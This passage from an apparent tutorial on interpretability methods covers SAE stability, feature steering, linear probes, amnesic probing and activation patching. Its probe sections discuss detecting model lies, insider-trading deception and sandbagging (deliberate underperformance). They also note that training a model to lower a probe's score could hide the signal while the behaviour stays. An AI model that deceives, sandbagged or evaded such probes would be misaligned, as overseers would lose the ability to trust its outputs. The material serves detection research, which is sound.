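The penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

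For the steering test, they sampled 300 live features from each SAE, generated a description of each feature, and steered with the feature on three prompts. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the description. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

The totals differ because the researchers left out 115 of the 300 features from the penalized SAE that never received a valid description. If all of these count as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance. The penalty seems to help among features that can be described, but it may help very little for a live feature picked at random.

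### How hard a feature is to steer

Steering with even a stable feature may require a high strength to change the output. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the dictionary's geometry predicts the strength needed. They selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that affected the model's output. They steered with each feature on 100 prompts at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

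The minimum effective strength, α*, is the lowest steering strength tested that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. If a model refuses 20% of prompts without steering, 27% at strength 2 and 33% at strength 3, then α* is 3. If no tested strength is enough, the feature never reaches the threshold.

Khan and colleagues measured crowding as the average cosine between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. In most of the models, more crowded features needed weaker steering. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and α* among the features that reached the threshold.

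| Model | Layer (relative depth) | Never reached threshold | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 (77%) | 12 of 100 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, larger dictionary | 20 (77%) | 11 of 100 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 (85%) | 27 of 100 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 (48%) | 2 of 75 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 (86%) | 46 of 100 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 (47%) | 0 of 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 (72%) | 0 of 300 | −0.220 |
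| Qwen3-8B | 18 (50%) | 15 of 113 | about 0 |

Their explanation is that steering along one direction also moves the activation along its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding 5 units of one adds 2 units along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, weaker steering is enough. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction. This suggests that ease of steering depends on which neighbours a feature has, and crowding may predict much less for behaviours other than refusal, the only one tested.

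Khan and colleagues conclude that the relationship is stronger in the 9B model than in the 2B model, based on layer 20 correlations of −0.546 and −0.288. But layer 20 is about halfway through the 9B model and three quarters of the way through the 2B model. At a similar relative depth, the correlation is stronger in the 2B model (−0.512 at layer 22) than in the 9B model (−0.327 at layer 36, where far more features also failed to reach the threshold). These results can't separate the effect of size from that of depth.

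The prediction is also only a rough ranking. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold had an α* of 2, 3 or 5, and a regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation. The refusal counts are noisy too, because the keyword classifier missed about 42% of refusals when checked against an independent judge.

In Qwen3-8B, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, so choosing the more crowded features would have favoured ones that failed.

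Crowding may also cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues left for later work. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features of a later SAE changed noticeably. In GPT-2-small, crowding was the best single predictor of this count, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was the size of the direction's immediate effect on the logits. A crowded feature may therefore be easy to steer but imprecise, so it makes sense to measure both ease of steering and side effects on a few features before using geometry to choose the rest.

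### Working with several seeds

Because the features depend so much on the seed, it is safer to train several SAEs with different seeds and keep the features that recur. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. It would also be sensible to vary the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept it fixed, which probably makes the features easier to match across seeds.

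Four extra SAEs are enough to rule out most unstable features. A feature that recurs in half of all runs has only a 6% chance of appearing in all four. A feature that recurs in 80% of runs has a 41% chance, so appearing in all four doesn't show that a feature is stable by Gerasimov and colleagues' standard. For features that do appear in all four, one should also check that the matched versions fire on the same tokens.

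Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the recurring features by pooling the dictionaries, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 features that recurred most often and training the result briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse on a test of whether removing features affects only the intended concept.

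Researchers who can't train several SAEs can estimate stability from one. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to do this using crowding and five other statistics in Pythia-70M, and it worked almost as well in larger Pythia models. In GPT-2, it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics to that model. Comparing published SAEs can't always replace training new ones with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

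If a group of related features, such as those for days of the week, changes from seed to seed, one can treat the group as a subspace. A singular value decomposition of the features' directions gives the r main dimensions and a matrix P that projects onto them. One can read the group from an activation h with Ph and remove it with h − Ph.

To check that the subspace is reproducible, one collects the corresponding directions from another SAE as the columns of a matrix X and computes the share that falls inside it:

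share = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

A random subspace would capture about r/d, or 0.7% for five dimensions out of 768. Gerasimov and colleagues made this kind of comparison for all unstable features together, so any smaller group needs its own comparison.

Steering still requires a single direction within the subspace. One option is to take the difference between the mean activations on, for example, texts about Monday and texts about Friday, and project it onto the subspace with P. If two SAEs have different features but the same subspace, this gives the same steering vector for both.

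## Training a probe and testing what its accuracy shows

A probe's score depends on the choice of labels, the layer and token position, the split between training and test data, the flexibility of the classifier, and the baseline. A mistake in any of these choices can raise or lower the score for reasons unrelated to what the model represents. Even a well-controlled score doesn't show whether the model uses the probed property, because testing that requires an intervention.

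### Choosing the labels

A probe's training labels have to match what the probe is claimed to detect. A lie detector needs examples in which a model outputs something it represents as false, but a collection of false outputs also contains honest mistakes. To separate the two, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked a model each question twice, first on its own and then with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie and an unchanged answer as honest.

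Labels taken from the model's own output cause a different problem, because the probe may only detect the answer the model is about to give. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) probed two language models navigating a grid, using two kinds of label. The first was the move the model would make if interrupted at that point in its reasoning. The second, taken from the map, was whether the goal lay to the left or right.

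### Choosing the layer and position

A poor choice of position can make a property look absent. Dimofte and colleagues translated each activation into word probabilities and ranked positions by how strongly they favoured direction words. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions predicted the next move with 65.5% accuracy at other random positions and 75.1% at the highest-ranked ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The choice of layer mattered less, since accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20.

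Researchers usually train a probe at every candidate layer and position and keep the best. Reporting that probe's score on the same data used to select it overstates its accuracy. With 200 test examples, the accuracy of a probe that guesses between two classes has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 320 such probes (32 layers times 10 positions) would typically reach about 60% if their errors were independent. Researchers should therefore choose the layer and position on validation data and report the score on a third set.

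If a label describes a whole response, the researcher also has to combine the token scores into one. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also considers the last token's score, the maximum score and several weighted averages. A plain average can dilute a signal that appears in only a few tokens, while one noisy token can determine the maximum.

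### Splitting the data

A random split often puts near-copies of the same example in both the training and test sets, and a probe can then score well by recognising them. *Decodable but Not Actionable*, the study of geometric constraints in technical drawings, kept all pairs of shapes from one drawing in the same set.

A stricter test holds out a whole topic from training. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies using facts about one subject (geography, science or history), then tested it on each of the other two. The probe separated honest answers from lies perfectly in all six combinations. The paper did not test transfer to another format, so the probe may still depend on how the lies were elicited.

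Format can be a strong confound. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) concerns probes that seem to distinguish three modes of reasoning, using examples from three datasets. It proposes four checks:

- Train the same probe to predict which dataset an example came from.
- Try to predict the reasoning mode from the number of answer options alone.
- Repeat the test using only questions with four options.
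- Predict the activations from format features, subtract the prediction, and train a new probe on what remains.

If the last probe's accuracy falls to chance, the researchers conclude that the original probe detected only the format. But the format features include the dataset's identity, so if each reasoning mode came from a single dataset, subtracting dataset identity would make the class averages equal. Accuracy would then fall to chance whatever the original probe had detected. The design can separate mode from format only if each mode appears in several formats.

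Changing one part of the input can expose a similar shortcut. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a probe on a robot-control model predicted how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95 (it explained 95% of the variance). The researchers then changed the instruction, for example from moving a pear to moving an apple, while the images still showed the robot handling the pear. The probe's output hardly changed, so it probably relied mostly on the images. After they retrained it with swapped instructions at a different layer, its output did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33.

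### Limiting the probe's capacity

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself if the activations identify the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this using part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always have tag 17. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

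selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The MLP probes have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
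| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains almost nothing on the real task and memorises far more. A smaller hidden layer helped here, but dropout, a common way to limit a network's flexibility by switching off random inputs and units during training, did not.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

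*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language, because a word like "love" keeps one tag in the control but can be a noun or a verb in the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.5% on the control task. It was the worst probe tested by selectivity, although the researchers' other experiments gave evidence against that ranking. They question whether success on random tags must come from the probe, since the activations themselves may make the task easy. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

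Many later studies shuffle the labels of individual examples instead, which is a much weaker control. One example's shuffled label carries no information about another's, so even a probe that memorises the whole training set will score at chance on new data. *Decodable but Not Actionable* reports a gap of 0.56 to 0.60 between the scores on real and shuffled labels. This puts the shuffled score at about 0.12, close to the 0.125 expected from guessing among its eight classes. The shuffled score would be close to chance whatever the probe's capacity, so it is little evidence about that capacity.

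Capacity is less of a concern when the probe is a difference of means estimated on separate data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such probes with directions from randomised labels and with random directions, and accounts for how much each control's scores vary.

### Comparing with the input alone

A probe may be accurate because the labels can be predicted from the input text alone. To test this, researchers can train a classifier on simple features of the text, such as word counts, using the same labels and data split. It also helps to probe a copy of the network with random weights, because an untrained network already mixes its inputs in ways that a linear probe can exploit.

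*Decodable but Not Actionable* used both comparisons and scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes. One task was to tell whether a drawing had too few constraints, too many or the right number. Probes on eight pretrained models scored 0.72 to 0.74 and probes on untrained copies scored 0.68 to 0.69, so pretraining added little.

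On the other task, identifying the relation between two shapes, the pretrained models scored 0.68 to 0.72 and the untrained ones 0.48 to 0.55. Two baselines used the drawing's raw numbers as input. A linear classifier scored 0.37, and boosted decision trees scored 0.70. The models had therefore made the relation linearly readable, but a good nonlinear classifier could recover it about as well from the raw numbers.

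Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting a probe's score relative to two limits. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, where one can calculate the ceiling and floor exactly. When he changed the kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the target, not because the representation had become worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it.

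For ordinary text, we can only estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the recovered share look too high. The floor is easier to obtain, and knowing it is often sufficient to change a conclusion. Garg revisited four well-known results, on geography, the Othello board, truth and user demographics. Some held up when compared with a text-only floor, but the text itself largely explained others.

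### Truth and deception probes on new data

Ying and colleagues measured how well truth probes transfer in Llama-3.3-70B, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Their metric was AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Within each kind, the probes scored above 0.95, and they transferred well from one kind to another. But they scored only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with the user. They did no better when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, which reverses expectations so that a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this reversed data scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. Flipping its sign would give 0.72, so it had partly learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed.

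A model that adopts an expert's answer may have been persuaded, in which case it is not lying and a truth probe should not react. This could explain some of the failures on agreement with users, but the reversed data does not have this problem.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports similar failures between tasks and takes them as evidence against a universal truth direction. Ying and colleagues disagree, because a single probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one. A general direction can exist even if training on one kind of statement doesn't find it. But they tested the joint probe on the same kinds of data it was trained on, so its success does not show that it would catch a new kind of lie.

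A similarity measure that weights the cosine between two probes by the covariance of the test data explained the transfer scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained much less (0.56). But the weighted cosine is mathematically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so if one probe classifies that data almost perfectly, any probe that correlates with it will also do well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on the target data, so it cannot replace collecting labels for that data.

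A probe can score low on new data because the activations lack the information or because the probe's direction doesn't capture it. Training a second probe on the new data helps distinguish these causes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on these datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, respectively. The activations therefore contained the information for all three datasets, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer to them.

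### Removing what the probe reads

If a model uses a property, deleting it from the activations should make the model worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for grammatical properties in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe and removed the part of every activation along its weight vector:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

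They then trained a new probe on the result, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. With more than two classes, the probe has a weight vector for each class, and every round removes all of them.

Any large deletion can harm a model, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions. The second gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output stage. If this repairs the performance, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

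The table gives the results for the final layer, with the target word visible to the model. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal | Word accuracy, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
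| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

The coarse part of speech gives the clearest evidence that the model uses what a probe detects. Removing it lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by about 4. By contrast, the probe for phrase boundaries is about 25 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet removing the information it detects doesn't hurt word prediction at all. Some restored scores exceed 94% because retraining adds 3 to 4 points even without a removal.

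The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions destroys most of the model's performance. When the researchers hid the target word, targeted and random removal gave the same accuracy, 4.67%, so the test could not show whether the model uses grammatical relations.

### Why removal damages other information

Removing probe directions can delete too much, as the earlier two-coordinate LDA example shows. Only the first coordinate carried sentiment, but the LDA weights were proportional to (1, −0.9). Removing this direction changes the difference between the class averages from (1, 0) to about (0.45, 0.50), and a second probe can still classify about 60% of examples correctly. Removing the second probe's direction as well deletes both coordinates, including the one unrelated to sentiment. Removing the difference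 of means, (1, 0), would have made the class averages equal in one step and left the second coordinate intact.

Removing directions also affects any other property whose direction overlaps with them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that interpret and generate images. Probes could read spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing the candidate directions there harmed the models broadly because these directions overlapped with the largest components of the activations. A direction from the image-generation pathway was more specific. Removing it from BAGEL during text-only tasks lowered accuracy by 16.8 points more on spatial problems than on symbolic ones.

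A removal that has no effect is also inconclusive. The procedure deletes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may still use information about the property that is encoded nonlinearly. The model may also have finished using the property before the point of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would explain why removing that information at the end of the model changed nothing.

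### Counting in a vision transformer

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, represents each patch as a token, and adds a CLS token that collects information for the final classification. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a white grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then compared what probes could decode from each token with the effect of patching that token.

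In one experiment, the first image contained shapes A and B and the second only A. The researchers copied A's activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. If A's token described only A, this should change nothing, since A is in both images. But in the middle layers, patching changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes on such tokens still read the total count poorly. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, and patching had no effect.

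The CLS token behaved differently. Probes read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang found the same general patterns in 20 pairs of images.

The inert object tokens can't affect the answer because the classifier reads the CLS token, and attention has stopped copying information from them. The result for the middle CLS token doesn't show that the model ignores the count stored there, because later layers may overwrite the patched value with information from the unpatched object tokens. The weak probes on middle-layer objects may partly reflect the small dataset, which had only about 750 training images. The tokens may also contain only a rough trace of the total, since patching often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it. With three shapes, for instance,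 patching one of them raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

### A truth probe split into features

Tiwari and colleagues removed a truth probe's whole direction from the model, which flipped 18.1% of its True/False answers, so the direction as a whole does affect behaviour. They also deleted groups of SAE features related to the probe to find out which ones are responsible for this effect.

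They ranked features in two ways: by the dot product between the feature's direction and the probe's, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 12.1% of answers, while deleting the 16 best aligned with the probe flipped about 6%. The aligned features made up more of the activation, and deleting them moved the probe's score over three times as much, so the size of the deletion doesn't explain the difference.

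A feature's contribution to the probe's score depends on both its alignment and how active it is, but the first ranking ignores activity. In a third selection, the researchers chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the score. Deleting these features flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The features that determine this probe's score therefore do matter to the model, but the probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features those are.

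The flips did not make the model more honest. Of 800 answers, 90 changed, 86 of them from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33% when the model was prompted to give wrong answers. The study covers only one model, one layer and one SAE.

### Hierarchies in Llama and Qwen

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared reading a concept's parent category from activations with controlling the model's output, across several models. They used pairs such as Paris and France to estimate a direction for each parent category. Accuracy was the share of items for which the correct parent's direction had the highest dot product with the item's activation. To test causality, they subtracted the direction for "part of France", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now gave Germany a higher probability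 than France. They held out whole branches of each hierarchy, for example training on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on places in Asia and Africa.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B causality | Qwen3 14B accuracy | Qwen3 14B causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
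| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Average accuracy is nearly the same in the two models (0.76 and 0.78), but average causality is 0.49 in Llama and 0.30 in Qwen. For organisms, the Qwen directions are slightly more accurate for reading but much less effective for control. Random directions of the same length almost never worked in Llama (0.0014), so the successes in that model depend on which direction is used.

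The low scores show only that these directions are a weak way of changing the parent Qwen gives. They don't show that Qwen doesn't use the hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues kept only the items that the models classified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so Qwen must have some way of identifying the parent. Directions from one domain also kept much of their accuracy in other domains but lost most of their causal effect, so an intervention won't necessarily transfer just because the probe does.

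### When patching, steering and fine-tuning disagree

*Decodable but Not Actionable* found an especially large gap between the scores of linear probes and those of the models themselves. On the same pairs of shapes, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.73 in the eight models, while the models scored 0.03 to 0.34 when choosing among the eight relations. Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for the models' preferences for particular answers raised their scores to only 0.14 to 0.38.

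Patching often restored the probe's prediction, but steering rarely changed the model's answer. A third intervention, fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs, raised their scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. Probes trained on the same pairs scored 0.61–0.63, and decision trees using the input numbers scored at most 0.48.

These results are compatible because each procedure tests something different. The researchers measured patching by its effect on the probe, not on the model's answer. Steering adds one average direction to every example, so its failure rules out only that simple form of control. Fine-tuning changes weights in many parts of the network and may create new features as well as connect existing ones to the output. Its success therefore shows that the models can learn the task from few examples, but not that they already encoded the answer and failed to output it.

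### When a detector is enough

A probe used only as a detector can read information that the model doesn't use, as long as that information reliably accompanies the event of interest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses probes this way to flag conversations. The probes read activations that the model has already computed, so they need almost no extra compute. Classifiers that need more compute can then check the flagged cases.

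*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* also illustrates the point. Adding the probe's direction to the activations did not move the robot's actions towards those of a later stage of the task. But the probe still gave a useful alarm, which compares the predicted share of the task remaining with the share expected at time t:

alarm score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t / usual duration)

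If the robot is stuck, the prediction stops falling and the score rises. The researchers found this score competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures. However, the ordinary version of the probe doesn't use the instruction, so it may miss a robot that is making progress on the wrong task.

This argument applies to uses where the detector can be checked against known outcomes, such as flagging conversations for review, raising an alarm during operation, or searching stored activations for likely examples. It does not apply to claims about why a model acted as it did, or to choosing a direction to delete or steer. It also does not apply to training a model to lower the probe's score, because the training could remove the by-product that the probe detects and leave the behaviour in place.

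A detector also has to work on the inputs it will be used on. The truth probes that scored about 0.55 on lies told to agree with users would be almost useless for detecting such lies, whether or not what they read has a causal role in the model. Further training of the model can also weaken a detector. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version, even with new probes trained for each. Anyone using a detector should therefore retest it after every change to the model, on examples of each kind of case it is supposed to catch.

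## Patching whole activations

Deleting a direction from a model's activations shows whether the model needs information along that direction, but it can destroy other information too. Activation patching gives more control because it replaces activations with those from a similar prompt, which keeps most of what the two prompts have in common. The result still depends on the prompts, replacement values and output measure, and different choices can point to different parts of the network.

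### The procedure and the recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a question of fact. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one site with the saved one, and record the output.

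The site can be the whole residual stream at one layer and token position, or the output of a single component such as an MLP or an attention head. (An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel.) The usual output measure is the logit difference, here logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). As with the film reviews, the recovery score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

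Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The recovery is then (1 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 50%. A patch that changes nothing has a recovery of 0%, and one that shifts the logit difference further towards Rome has a negative recovery.

An activation in a late layer already contains what earlier layers contributed, so two sites on the same path can each score 100%. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that the site performs half of the computation.

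Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching the residual stream first and then smaller parts, such as single heads. They then use path patching, which passes the patched value to only one later component, to work out which components read from which. The score from patching a whole activation is also the reference for patches that replace only a learned part of it.

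### What the corrupted prompt determines

Patching finds only the parts of a network that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while replacing it with the same sentence in Italian shows where the model stores the language. Neither comparison would reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that detects that the answer should be a place.

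The results also depend on which words are changed. A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John" and measured the logit difference, they detected one of the three. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. Changing the second "John" affects how the model decides which name to copy, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" affects what the name movers copy.

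### Noise, averages and real prompts

Some researchers replace an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, rather than with a value from another prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues that resampled values, which come from another real input, are preferable because zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually have.

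Another approach corrupts the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, the noise produced a clear peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16, which seemed to support earlier claims that facts are recalled in the early to middle layers. With swapped words, the peak was between a fifth and half as high.

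The attention of the name movers suggests one reason that swapping words and adding noise give different results. On clean prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Swapping words preserved this pattern, with the roles of the two names reversed. With noise, they gave the two names nearly equal attention (26% and 21%). Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought back the full logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise.

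The noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as hide the information. It does not always exaggerate the result, though. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever a similar word with the same number of tokens is available.

### Logit difference, probability and accuracy

The same patch can get very different scores on different output measures. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers in the example above, logit differences of −1, 1 and 3 would give Paris probabilities of 27%, 73% and 95%. The patch recovers 50% of the logit difference but 68% of the probability. It recovers 100% of the accuracy, because Paris has become the top answer.

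Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a metric. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it tends to change the logits by a certain amount regardless of the other components. The resulting change in probability depends heavily on the initial probability. Accuracy doesn't measure contributions that leave the top answer unchanged.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the name's average probability was already only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead.

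The logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run favours the wrong answer and a patch that merely damages the model can therefore seem to help. If a patch made the logits for Paris and Rome equal, the logit difference would rise from −1 to 0. That would count as a 25% recovery, even if the patch had restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Looking at each answer's logit separately helps to detect this.

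### Restoring and disrupting

The procedure so far restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring back the behaviour. The reverse procedure puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, which disrupts the behaviour if the activation is necessary for it. Researchers often call the two directions denoising and noising, even when they use no random noise.

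Disrupting a component and restoring it can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both send the answer to a later component, and either one is enough. Disrupting only one has no effect because the other still supplies the answer, so a search that disrupts one component at a time finds neither. But restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so a search that restores one at a time finds both.

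If the later component needs both A and B, the pattern is reversed:

| How the components combine | Disrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | No effect | Full effect |
| A and B are both needed | Full effect | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example of components that depend on each other. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Disrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron's output brings it back, but restoring only the head's output does not, because the neuron still lacks the "Peace" input. Patching in both directions is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a component doesn't matter.

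### Self-repair

Later layers can also hide a component's importance by compensating when it is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer (removed its normal output), another layer made up for part of the loss. Unlike a redundant component, which supplies the answer all the time, such a backup contributes more only after the ablation.

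Heimersheim and Nanda estimate the compensation in that study at about 70%. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the correct answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. The head would still be detectable, but it would rank below a head that adds 1 and has no backup.

Compensation can also occur without a backup component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 small, found by earlier researchers, that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If an ablation weakens the prediction, the head suppresses it less, and part of the lost logit returns. The network seems to repair itself even though no other component has taken over the ablated component's function. Such a head can also weaken the effect of a restoring patch, because it would suppress the answer that the patch brings back.

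Self-repair can be estimated by subtracting the total drop in the logits when a head is removed from what the head adds to them directly. In the example above, the difference is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary pretraining text. Compensation occurred in many later layers of different models, but it was noisy and varied from head to head, so a fixed correction, such as multiplying every effect by three, would be unreliable. Direct effects are also harder to measure in layers far from the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives this as the reason all the compensating components found so far are in late layers.

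### Interaction effects

Redundancy and self-repair are both cases in which the effect of patching two parts together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = effect of A and B together − effect of A − effect of B

If the clean and corrupted logit differences are 4 apart, disrupting both members of a redundant pair has an effect of 4, while disrupting either alone has an effect of 0, so the interaction is 4. If both members are needed, disrupting either or both has an effect of 4, so the interaction is −4. Checking every pair takes a lot of compute, because a model with 1,000 heads has about half a million pairs.

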